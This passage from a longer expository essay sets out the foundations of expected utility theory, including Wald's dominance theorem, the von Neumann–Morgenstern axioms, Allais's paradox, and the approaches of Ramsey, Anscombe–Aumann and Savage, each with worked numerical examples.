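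The theorem also doesn't fix the scale of utility in each state, because dominance only compares options within the same state. If we double every utility for rain, umbrellas become (0, 6) and coffee becomes (2, 4). The same options are undominated, but coffee is now best when the probability of sun is between 1/2 and 4/5 instead of between 1/3 and 2/3. As with betting rates, the weights combine belief with how much the agent values a unit of payoff in each state. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't require states. If each entry in the list is a different person's utility, the same proof gives every person a weight in a collective decision, and those weights aren't beliefs.

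### Zero probabilities

If an option maximises expected utility under a distribution that gives every state a positive probability, nothing dominates it, because a dominating option would have a higher expected utility. This partial converse can fail when some probabilities are zero. A stallholder who is certain of sun is indifferent between (3, 0) and (3, 1), so she may choose (3, 0) although (3, 1) dominates it.

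An undominated option need not maximise expected utility under positive probabilities, but it does if the agent is mixing finitely many basic options. Rougier states the theorem with positive probabilities for finitely many states. With finitely many basic options, the directions in which the agent could move from x towards another reachable list form a closed set, and none of them is a pure improvement. We can then use the strict separation that gave positive weights when we ruled out weak arbitrage.

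The stronger form of the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options, as a reader of Demski's post showed with a forecasting problem. Suppose a forecaster states a probability of sun and loses the square of the error, as under the scoring rule in the last section. Stating 0 is undominated, because it is the only forecast that loses nothing if it rains. But if the forecaster gives sun any positive probability, the best forecast is that probability, not 0. Moving from 0 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.0199 if it is sunny and increases it by 0.0001 if it rains, a ratio of 199 to 1. Moving only to 0.001 improves the ratio to 1,999 to 1. So however small the positive probability of sun, some small move lowers the expected loss. Demski had claimed the stronger form and withdrew it in response.

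The link between dominance and expected utility can be repaired in two ways. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite sequence of sets of weights. Its theorem is about the welfare of people, but it can be applied to states. The agent finds the best options under one set of weights, some of which may be zero, then chooses among those with another set, and so on until she has used a set whose weights are all positive. An option is undominated exactly when it survives some such sequence. The stallholder who is certain of sun would use positive weights to break the tie between (3, 0) and (3, 1), and choose (3, 1).

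Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, instead let a state have an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The forecaster who states 0 can then give sun an infinitesimal probability, under which no other ordinary forecast does better. Their result also covers infinitely many states, where the classical theorems need strong conditions. Without those conditions, some undominated procedures are not Bayes solutions under any ordinary distribution.

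If we allow some states to have probability zero, a weaker condition is enough. One option *strictly* dominates another if it is better in every state, which corresponds to a sure loss rather than a weak arbitrage. With finitely many states and basic options, an option maximises expected utility under some distribution, possibly one with zeros, exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it.

Game theorists know this as Pearce's lemma. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what the players' rationality and information imply about a game's outcome. In a game, the other player's possible actions take the place of the states, and an action is sensible if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) credits the lemma to both Wald and Pearce and uses it to study which sequences of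 actions a Bayesian might choose.

Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, proves the lemma with the maxmin theorem for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the stallholder's case, suppose an opponent picks the probability of sun and the stallholder then picks a replacement for newspapers. The opponent does best with a probability of 1/2, and even then the stallholder gains 0.5 by switching to ice cream or umbrellas. By the maxmin theorem, she can guarantee the same gain if she has to choose first, without knowing the probability. So a single mixture must beat newspapers by at least 0.5 in both kinds of weather, and the even coin toss does.

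### Losses that are already averages

Wald studied the decisions of statisticians, who see some data before they act. Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a batch of parts. The inspector loses 4 by rejecting a good batch and 10 by accepting a bad one. A test passes 90 per cent of good batches and 20 per cent of bad ones. The inspector chooses a rule for what to do after each result.

A rule's loss for a good batch depends on the test result, so Wald averaged the loss over the possible results, weighting each by its known chance. This average is the rule's *risk*. The rule "accept if the batch passes" has a risk of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for a good batch and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for a bad one. Because Wald's theorem compares risks, it takes as given the test's error rates and the chances of any randomising device. It derives only the probabilities of a good and a bad batch.

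Demski removes the error rates by making the test result part of the state, so that each state fixes the result. The inspector then faces four states instead of two:

| Rule | Risk if good | Risk if bad | Good, passes | Good, fails | Bad, passes | Bad, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reject all | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept if it passes | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
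| Accept if it fails | 3.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Accepting only the batches that fail the test is foolish, because accepting only those that pass has a lower risk in both columns. In the four-state version, however, no rule dominates the foolish one, because it is the only rule that loses nothing both when a good batch fails and when a bad one passes. It would suit an inspector who thought the test was usually wrong, an opinion that the error rates had ruled out. Without them, the theorem assumes less and therefore excludes fewer rules.

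The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an extreme example, in which someone considers stabbing a pencil into their own eye. In some conceivable world, gods are watching and would reward this more than any other act. If the list of states includes that world, stabbing the pencil is undominated, so by the theorem it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. Avoiding dominated options is therefore a demanding standard only if the list of states is short or some chances are already known.

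### One decision at a time

Suppose the stallholder can also sign two contracts that depend on the weather. The first gives her −3 if it is sunny and 2 if it rains, the second gives her 2 if it is sunny and −3 if it rains, and refusing either contract gives her 0. Signing the first is undominated, because it is better than refusing if it rains, and it maximises expected utility if the probability of sun is at most 2/5. Signing the second is also undominated, and it maximises expected utility if the probability of sun is at least 3/5. If she signs both, she loses 1 whatever the weather.

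Applying Wald's theorem to each contract separately gives a distribution for each choice, but no single distribution fits both. To get a single distribution, we have to judge her whole policy. Her four policies are to sign both contracts (−1, −1), to sign only one of them (−3, 2) or (2, −3), or to sign neither (0, 0). Signing neither contract dominates signing both. Any undominated policy maximises her total expected utility under some distribution. Because the payoffs add, each of her choices must also maximise expected utility under that same distribution. Otherwise she could raise the total by changing that choice alone.

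This last step, like combining bets, requires payoffs to add. Suppose the contracts share a delivery van, so that signing both is worth (1, 1). Signing both is then undominated, and it is the best policy when the probability of sun is 1/2. But at that probability, either contract alone has an expected utility of −0.5, so the distribution that justifies the policy doesn't justify each choice separately.

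If we judge decisions separately, we can also miss that an agent isn't using probabilities at all. Suppose a stallholder looks only at her payoff in the worst state and randomises to make it as high as possible. When ice cream is worth (3, 0) and umbrellas are worth (0, 3), she tosses a fair coin to choose between them and gets (1.5, 1.5), which fits a probability of sun of 1/2. At another stall, where umbrellas are worth only (0, 1), she sells ice cream with a chance of 1/4 and gets (0.75, 0.75), which fits only a probability of 1/4. The weather is the same at both stalls, so no single probability fits both choices.

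*On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* (Chaganty, 1986) proves a general result of this kind. With finitely many states and suitable conditions on the options, some undominated procedure has the best possible worst case, and it is a Bayes solution under the least favourable distribution. That distribution depends on the options, so it can change from one decision to the next. If the stallholder runs both stalls on the same day and her utilities add, her total is (2.25, 2.25). She could have had (3, 3) by selling umbrellas at the stall where they are worth more and ice cream at the other. An agent who considered the worst state of the combined total would notice this.

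An inspector's rule specifies an action for each test result. Rougier proves that, when there are finitely many actions, minimising expected loss after each observation, using probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, gives a rule with the lowest expected risk. Suppose 30 per cent of batches are bad. After a pass, the probability of a bad batch is 0.06/0.69, or about 9 per cent, so accepting has an expected loss of about 0.87 and rejecting about 3.65. After a failure, the probability is 0.24/0.31, or about 77 per cent, and rejecting has the lower expected loss. This argument for conditioning does not require a bookmaker. Like Lewis's argument, though, it applies to plans that the agent makes before seeing the evidence.

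Several people's choices can also be sensible separately but exploitable together. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, treat a player's choice of strategy as accepting a bet: the player agrees to receive the chosen strategy's payoffs in exchange for those of any alternative, in an amount that an outside observer picks. In one of their games, Row always does better by one unit with "top" than with "bottom". Column does better by one unit with "left" if Row plays top, and with "right" if Row plays bottom. The observer picks an amount of two for Row playing bottom instead of top, and one for Column playing right instead of left. If they play bottom and right, she loses 1 to Column but wins 2 from Row. She never loses overall, and she gains unless they play top and left. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is safe from all such arbitrage exactly when it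 has a positive probability in some *correlated equilibrium*, which is a joint distribution over everyone's strategies under which each player, on learning only their own part, does best to follow it. The proof assumes that the players' utilities are known, or that their utility is linear in money. Players who avoid arbitrage therefore act as if they shared a prior distribution, which game theorists often simply assume.

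### The theorem as a foundation for expected utility

Demski prefers Wald's theorem to Dutch book arguments as a justification for expected utility, for the familiar reasons that belief is not the same as willingness to bet and that the losses in Dutch book arguments are hypothetical. Wald's theorem concerns the options an agent actually has. We can help an agent who chooses badly by pointing out a better option, rather than threatening to exploit the agent.

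Finding something better may be hard. Newspapers are a poor choice, but a stallholder who switches to ice cream will regret it if it rains. Only mixtures that give ice cream a probability from 1/3 to 2/3 dominate newspapers. Rougier points out that in statistics, too, knowing that a rule is dominated doesn't tell you which rule dominates it, and an arbitrary undominated rule may be worse than the original in some states. Statisticians still widely use maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the data most probable, although Charles Stein showed that other estimates sometimes dominate them when the loss is the squared error.

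Carlsmith also counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, because passing over a dominating option is an unusually clear mistake. But he warns against reading too much into it. In his example, a farmer who cares only about apples can plant apples or carrots. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting apples yields none and planting carrots yields five apples. A farmer who is 99 per cent sure that the farm is normal expects 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still undominated, since nothing else does as well on the weird farm. It would maximise expected utility if the farmer thought the farm was weird with a probability of at least 2/3, but this farmer puts that probability at 1 per cent. The theorem shows that some probabilities would justify an undominated choice,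 not that the agent should choose by the probabilities it already has.

A reader of Demski's post objected along similar lines that the theorem rationalises a choice without describing how anyone made it. Two people may reach an undominated agreement by bargaining, and an observer can afterwards find weights for which the agreement maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, even though those weights played no part in the negotiation. Demski largely accepted the objection.

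Carlsmith's other reservation is that the theorem starts with a numerical utility function, and that its utilities are already expected utilities whenever the agent randomises. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, adds that the theorem applies only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single list of utilities for the hyperplane to touch. Thornley uses this in a wider argument against deriving expected utility from the avoidance of dominated strategies. Even if that argument fails, a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't show that an agent without them will choose a dominated option.

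## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utilities from given probabilities

Wald's theorem assumes numerical utilities and values an even chance of 3 or 0 at 1.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how an agent's preferences could determine these utilities. Daniel Bernoulli had already proposed weighting utilities by their probabilities in the eighteenth century. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their formula was the same as his, and their major impact came from basing it on axioms about preferences among risky prospects.

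### Lotteries and the four axioms

The agent chooses among lotteries whose chances it is told. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, imagines a person in heaven choosing which world God will create. God can offer any mixture of worlds by dividing a spinning wheel in the right proportions. The person knows the proportions, so they don't have to form an opinion about where the wheel will stop.

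Write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that gives L with chance p and M otherwise. The plus sign combines chances, not prizes, so an even mixture of $100 and nothing never pays $50. An outcome for certain also counts as a lottery. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers L to M, L ∼ M that it is indifferent, and L ≽ M that it likes L at least as much. The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≻ M, M ≻ L or L ∼ M.
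2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. That is, there are chances p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. For every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≻ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N.

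Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. Someone who refused any additional risk of death, however tiny, to eat at a good restaurant instead of a mediocre one would violate it. Carlsmith thinks accepting a small enough risk is right, since walking a few blocks to the restaurant already carries a larger one.

To illustrate independence, he supposes that you prefer a world of puppies to a world of mud, and that God will toss a coin and create a world of flowers if it lands heads. You should then want puppies rather than mud if it lands tails, however you feel about flowers, because the chance of flowers is the same whichever you choose for tails.

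The theory also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chance of each outcome. An even chance of getting a ticket with an even chance of winning $100 counts as a 0.25 chance of $100. Border (1984), in *Aspects of normative decision theory*, includes this rule in the definition of the objects of choice. The theory can represent someone's enjoyment of the suspense of a second draw only if the suspense is part of the outcome.

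### The proof

The theorem is that if an agent satisfies these axioms, we can give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Carlsmith proves this for finitely many outcomes by measuring each one against the best and the worst, using a proof from a textbook by the philosopher Martin Peterson. For example, if the prizes are $100, $40 and $0, and the agent prefers more money to less, he measures the $40 prize against $100 and $0.

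The agent always prefers a higher chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, to a lower one. For example, a 0.9 chance and a 0.5 chance both include a 0.5 chance of $100 and a 0.1 chance of nothing. With the remaining 0.4 probability, the first gives $100 and the second gives nothing, so by independence the agent prefers the first.

The agent next chooses between $40 for certain and a lottery with a chance p of $100. It prefers the $40 when p is 0 and the lottery when p is 1, so its preference must switch at some p in between. By completeness, at that point it either prefers one option or is indifferent. If it preferred the $40, continuity would let us raise p slightly without changing its preference, so the switch would come later. If it preferred the lottery, we could lower p slightly without changing its preference, so the switch would come earlier. It must therefore be indifferent. If the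 switch comes at 0.6, we give $100 a utility of 1, $40 a utility of 0.6 and $0 a utility of 0.

The agent now chooses between two lotteries. L pays $40 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. M pays $100 with probability 0.45, $40 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.45.

The agent is indifferent between $40 and a 0.6 chance of $100, so independence implies that it is also indifferent to substituting that chance for the $40 prize in either lottery. After the substitution, both lotteries pay either $100 or nothing. L reduces to a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 chance of $100, and M to a 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51 chance. A higher chance of $100 is better, so by transitivity the agent prefers L to M, even though L pays $36 on average and M pays $49.

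0.54 and 0.51 are the expected utilities of L and M. With any finite number of outcomes, the same procedure turns each lottery into a chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst outcome, every outcome gets the same utility.

The proof applies even to a choice that the agent faces only once, because the average comes from multiplying the chances in a two-stage draw, not from repeating the choice. People often defend expected utility by pointing out that it gives the best results in the long run, but Carlsmith thinks this is not enough for a one-time choice, such as a choice of career.

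### The scale and zero point of utility

We chose 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes arbitrarily. Suppose v is another utility function whose expected values fit the same preferences. Write b for the best outcome and w for the worst. The agent is indifferent between an outcome x and a lottery that gives b with a chance of u(x) and w otherwise, so

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)]u(x).

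So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If v gives $100 a utility of 30 and $0 a utility of 10, it must give $40 a utility of 22. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The utility of $40 is always six tenths of the way from the utility of $0 to the utility of $100. The ratio between two utilities depends on the scale, however, so utilities of 30 and 10 don't mean that $100 is three times as good as nothing.

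Other transformations change what the agent would choose. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which rank the prizes in the same order. But an agent with these utilities would be indifferent between $40 and a 0.36 chance of $100, rather than a 0.6 chance. Unlike a ranking of sure outcomes, preferences among lotteries therefore determine the utilities except for their scale and zero point.

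The 0.6 doesn't mean the agent would enjoy $40 six tenths as much as $100. The agent might enjoy each extra dollar less than the one before, or it might dislike risk, and we can't tell which from its choices among lotteries.

### Comparison with the no-arbitrage theorem

Gilboa (2009), in *Savage's Theorem*, calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "almost completely symmetric" to de Finetti's. The two compare as follows:

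| | No-arbitrage theorem | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The money each gamble pays in each state | The chance of each outcome in each lottery |
| Derived | Probabilities of states | Utilities of outcomes |
| Objects judged | Gambles | Lotteries |
| Premise that makes the result linear | Additivity of acceptable bets | Independence |
| Uniqueness | One distribution if the agent prices enough gambles, otherwise usually a set | One utility function, apart from its scale and zero point |
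| What a violator suffers | An incoherent agent can lose money in every state | The agent's preferences are inconsistent with an axiom |

Nau describes the two theories as mirror images because they exchange the roles of chances and payoffs. A gamble is a list of payoffs x(s), and the agent values it at Σ p(s)x(s), using the probabilities p(s) as fixed weights. A lottery is a list of chances P(o), and the agent values it at Σ P(o)u(o), using the utilities u(o) as fixed weights.

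We can therefore also find the utilities with a separating hyperplane. We list the chances of $100, $40 and $0 in that order. Exchanging $40 for a 0.6 chance of $100 turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.6, 0, 0.4), a change of (0.6, −1, 0.4). Independence implies that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on the lottery the agent starts with, and that a mixture of two improvements is also an improvement. The improvements therefore form a convex set that doesn't include making no change. A flat surface through the point of no change separates them from everything else, and continuity ensures that none of them lies on the surface. The coefficients in the surface's equation are the utilities.

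In the example, the change (0.6, −1, 0.4) leaves the agent indifferent, so it must lie on the surface, and

0.6u($100) − u($40) + 0.4u($0) = 0.

Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do 30, 22 and 10. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect any choice, because the chances in a lottery sum to 1 and so every lottery's value rises by the same amount. Adding a constant to every probability would change how the agent ranked gambles, because the sum of the payoffs varies from gamble to gamble. The price of cash also fixes the scale of the probabilities.

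Border derives the Dutch book theorem and a theorem about expected utility from the same result on linear inequalities, which Paul Gordan published in 1873. In *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, Wakker and Zank (1999) look for a common derivation that also covers Ramsey's theory.

The table makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem look better on uniqueness than it really is, because the theorem assumes complete preferences. The lecture slides *De Finetti and the Dutch books* make the same assumption about gambles. If an agent's preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and additive, and it never objects to extra money in any state, then exactly one probability distribution represents them. (The slides should also exclude an agent that is indifferent between all gambles, since every distribution would give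 that agent's preferences the wrong ranking.)

Nau points out that without completeness, an agent's preferences among lotteries give a set of utility functions rather than a single one. Suppose the agent prefers a sure $40 to a chance of winning $100 if that chance is below 0.5, prefers the gamble if the chance is above 0.7, and can't decide in between. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, any utility from 0.5 to 0.7 for $40 fits these preferences. This agent resembles someone who will buy a ticket that pays $1 if a horse wins for up to 50 cents, but will sell it only for 70 cents or more.

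The slides call additivity a version of independence. Under both, an agent choosing between two options can ignore whatever they have in common. But an agent with two bets receives both payoffs in the same state, so winning one can change how much the other is worth, whereas an agent with a mixture of two lotteries receives only one of them.

An agent can therefore satisfy independence and still be averse to risk. The agent with logarithmic utility accepted a bet on a coin but refused to double it, which violates additivity. It still satisfies independence because it maximises expected utility.

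The last row of the table also needs a qualification. An incoherent agent is exposed to a sure loss if its acceptable bets add up, but we have already seen agents that violate additivity and never face one. It is fairer to compare an agent that violates additivity with one that violates independence, and neither has to lose money. No-arbitrage has an advantage only if we grant that bets add up. An opponent can then construct a sure loss for any agent whose bets still don't fit a probability distribution.

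### Allais's choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people make and that violate independence. Border gives a version with two pairs of lotteries. We can represent them by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| A₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
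| B₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer A₁ to B₁. If they are unlikely to win either way, they would rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But they also prefer B₂ to A₂, because they would rather have a certain $1 million than take a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing.

Within each pair, the two lotteries pay the same on tickets 12–100. On tickets 1–11, A₁ pays the same as A₂, and B₁ pays the same as B₂. Independence therefore implies that an agent that prefers A₁ to B₁ must also prefer A₂ to B₂.

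Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $0 has a utility of 0, and $1 million has a utility of v. Preferring A₁ requires 0.1 > 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11. Preferring B₂ requires v > 0.1 + 0.89v, so v must be above 10/11. An expected-utility maximiser could therefore have either preference, but not both.

Neither choice exposes the agent to a sure loss. Suppose she faces both pairs, with a separate draw for each, and chooses A₁ and B₂. She is certain to receive at least $1 million. The lotteries she turned down might have paid nothing, so they would not have paid more than her choices in every state.

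Border finds a different fault in her choices. Suppose a fair coin decides which pair she faces. If she chooses A₁ from the first pair and B₂ from the second, she has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. Choosing B₁ and A₂ instead would give her exactly the same chances, even though she strictly prefers A₁ to B₁ and B₂ to A₂.

Now suppose we raise A₂'s chance of $1 million from 89 to 89.2 per cent and lower its chance of nothing from 1 to 0.8 per cent. If she still prefers B₂, the plan she rejects has a 50.1 per cent chance of $1 million and a 44.9 per cent chance of nothing, with the same chance of $5 million as before. The rejected plan *stochastically dominates* hers, meaning that for every amount of money it gives her at least as high a chance of receiving that much or more, and for at least one amount a higher chance.

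Border proves this in general. Suppose an agent chooses from several finite sets of lotteries over money. Either some utility function that increases with money makes every choice the best in its set, or the sets can be picked at random so that a mixture of rejected lotteries offers chances at least as good as the agent's choices do. This random combination of choices corresponds to the combination of bets in a Dutch book. But being stochastically dominated is a weaker fault than a sure loss, because the agent's choices can still turn out better. If the coin picks the second pair, for instance, she gets $1 million for certain, while the improved A₂ could leave her with nothing.

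She also gets the worse chances only if she makes the two choices separately. If she compared the two complete plans before the coin toss, she could choose the better one. To take her money, an opponent would have to offer her a series of trades and would need to know whether she plans ahead.

Border says it is unclear why a decision maker ought to want to obey independence. Carlsmith finds independence attractive and isn't much troubled by Allais's choices, because he thinks any fear or regret should be part of the outcome. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a lottery she would probably have lost anyway. If these are different outcomes, ticket 1 doesn't pay the same in A₁ and A₂, and Allais's choices don't violate independence.

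If we can redescribe outcomes freely enough, we can make almost any choices fit the axioms. Carlsmith replies that the outcomes should reflect what the agent really cares about. She can use this defence if she would regret missing the million, but otherwise redescribing the outcomes doesn't remove the conflict between her choices.

### Choices without given chances

Suppose the agent that values $40 as much as a 0.6 chance of $100 can choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if horse A wins. It should take the ticket if it thinks A has a better than 0.6 chance of winning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives this threshold, but not the agent's probability that A will win. The agent could have the same preferences among lotteries whether it thought A was certain to win or certain to lose.

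*Ramsey and Savage*, a book chapter on decision theory, compares a bet that pays $5 if Duke wins a college basketball final with a bet that pays $10 if a fair die lands on 3 or higher. The second bet has a 2/3 chance of winning, so we can use the theory to value it, but we can't use it to value the first without a probability that Duke will win.

The agent could use its own degrees of belief as the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, theorists often interpret the probabilities in expected utility theory this way, although the formalism doesn't require it, and von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as objective chances. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, the axioms apply to the agent's preferences among lotteries whose chances match its beliefs. But the agent would already need numerical beliefs that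 obey the laws of probability to use the theorem.

Gilboa concludes that the two theorems are incomplete even together, because one measures utilities from given probabilities and the other measures probabilities from given utilities. An agent that starts with neither therefore can't apply either theorem.

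## Ramsey, Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann: deriving both together

Ramsey and Savage each derived probabilities and utilities together, without de Finetti's money payoffs or von Neumann and Morgenstern's known chances. Anscombe and Aumann kept known chances, which makes the derivation much shorter, but used them to measure beliefs about events with unknown chances. All three theorems assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, and none involves a sure loss.

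### Ramsey's even-odds proposition

Ramsey needed an event with a known probability to measure utilities, but he needed utilities to measure probabilities. He started with a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half, which he could identify without knowing any utilities.

The agent must not care about this proposition in itself. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral". Let N be the proposition that the number on a stranger's bus ticket is even, and suppose the agent would rather go on a trip round the world than stay at home. We offer it a choice between the trip if N is true and home if N is false, and the same arrangement with the trip and home swapped. If the agent is indifferent, its degree of belief in N is one half. Write b for that degree of belief, and T and H for the utilities of the trip and home. Indifference means that

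bT + (1 − b)H = bH + (1 − b)T,

so (2b − 1)(T − H) = 0. Since T and H differ, b must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives this algebra and shows why N has to be neutral. If N were the proposition that the agent will break a leg this month, the trip would be worth less with N true than with N false, and we couldn't write T on both sides.

N now works like a fair coin, although nobody has told the agent its chance. We can give the trip a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a week at the seaside and an option that gives the trip if N is true and home otherwise, the week has a utility of 0.5. An outcome halfway between the seaside and the trip has a utility of 0.75. We can find the utility of any outcome as precisely as we like by repeated halving, provided there are enough different outcomes to supply the midpoints.

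The utilities then measure the agent's other degrees of belief. Suppose a weekend in Paris has a utility of 0.4, and the agent is indifferent between the weekend and an option that gives the trip (utility 1) if horse A wins and home (utility 0) if it loses. If q is the agent's degree of belief that A will win, then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.4, so q is 0.4.

This calculation weights A's losing by 1 − q. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Ramsey's definition presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. Hedden found the same assumption in the link between beliefs and betting rates, so switching from money to utility doesn't remove it. The method also needs the agent to have at least one neutral proposition. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and proves a new one that doesn't need such propositions.

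### Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries

In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined a horse race with a roulette wheel. The race determines the state, an act assigns a lottery to each state, and the wheel settles the lottery. For example, an act might give a 0.7 chance of the trip if A wins, a week at the seaside if B wins, and home if C wins. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) write in *About Subjective Probability* that this became one of the most used frameworks in axiomatic decision theory.

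We mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. An even mixture of "the trip if A wins, otherwise home" and "the trip if B wins, otherwise home" gives a 0.5 chance of the trip and a 0.5 chance of home if A or B wins, and home for certain if C wins. Acts now mix as lotteries do, so we can require preferences among acts to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, as HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* sets them out. By the same reasoning as before, every act f has a value V(f), and the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their chances.

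It follows that V is a sum with one term for each state. Let h be the act of staying at home whichever horse wins, and set V(h) = 0. Let f_A be the act that gives f's lottery if A wins and home otherwise, and define f_B and f_C similarly. Now mix these three acts in equal parts. If A wins, the mixture gives f's lottery with a chance of 1/3 and home with a chance of 2/3, and the same goes for B and C. But we would get exactly the same act by mixing f, with a chance of 1/3, and h, with a chance of 2/3. Therefore

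⅓[V(f_A) + V(f_B) + V(f_C)] = ⅓V(f) + ⅔V(h) = ⅓V(f),

and V(f) = V(f_A) + V(f_B) + V(f_C). Each term depends only on the lottery in one state and is linear in that lottery's chances, so it is an expected utility. The agent has a utility function for each state, and it values an act by adding up the three expected utilities.

This doesn't yet determine each horse's probability of winning. Suppose that replacing home with the trip adds 4 to an act's value if A wins and 3 if any other horse wins. The agent may think A is the most likely winner, or it may enjoy travelling more after A has won. Nau notes that the expected utility axioms alone don't separate probability from utility, and that doing so takes an additional axiom.

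The usual one is *state-independence*: the agent ranks lotteries in the same way in every state that it doesn't treat as impossible. The three utility functions then represent the same preferences among lotteries, so they can differ only in scale and zero point. Home has a value of 0 in all of them, which leaves only the scale. If u is 1 for the trip, 0.7 for the seaside and 0 for home, then

V(f) = 4u(f if A wins) + 3u(f if B wins) + 3u(f if C wins),

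where u of a lottery is its expected utility. Dividing by 10 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which are the agent's probabilities.

The seaside adds 2.8 if A wins and 2.1 if B wins. If it added 2.8 and 1.5 instead, the agent would prefer the seaside to a 0.6 chance of the trip if A won, but not if B won. That violates state-independence, so no single utility function would fit both states.

We can also find the probabilities directly. *A definition of subjective probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of notes on the original paper, explains that the probability of A is the utility of an act that pays the best prize if A wins and the worst prize otherwise. The agent is indifferent between that act and a 0.4 chance of winning the trip on the wheel. In the original paper, the wheel could also spin before the race, and Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent didn't care which came first.

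### Savage's axioms

Savage did not use the wheel in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, the second edition of his 1954 book). His acts assign an outcome to each state. He introduces his best-known axiom with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*, and thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

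As stated, the principle mentions knowledge, which Savage's formal theory doesn't include, so he turned it into a condition on preferences. His main axioms are:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. If two acts agree with each other in some states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what they give in those states. This is the formal version of the sure-thing principle.
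3. Learning that an event has happened never changes how the agent ranks outcomes, unless it had treated the event as impossible.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. The agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them leaves the preference as it was.

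Mr Smith, a surgeon, violates the third axiom if his wife's death would make him give up worldly goods. He violates the fourth axiom if her death would only make him more cautious.

To define "more probable", Savage imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good, and we promise to exchange both for good eggs whatever happens, so he has no other stake in the answer. If he bets on the brown egg, it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. By the fourth axiom, he would make the same choice for any prize worth having.

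The resulting ranking of events behaves much as a ranking by probability should. Suppose neither B nor C can happen together with D. Then B is more probable than C exactly when "B or D" is more probable than "C or D". Bets on "B or D" and "C or D" pay the same if D happens, so by the sure-thing principle D can't affect the comparison.

De Finetti asked whether a ranking with these properties always comes from some set of numerical probabilities. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it need not, using five states, a to e. Border gives their example, in which the agent considers

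- a more probable than "b or d",
- "c or d" more probable than "a or b",
- "b or e" more probable than "a or d", and
- "a, b or d" more probable than "c or e".

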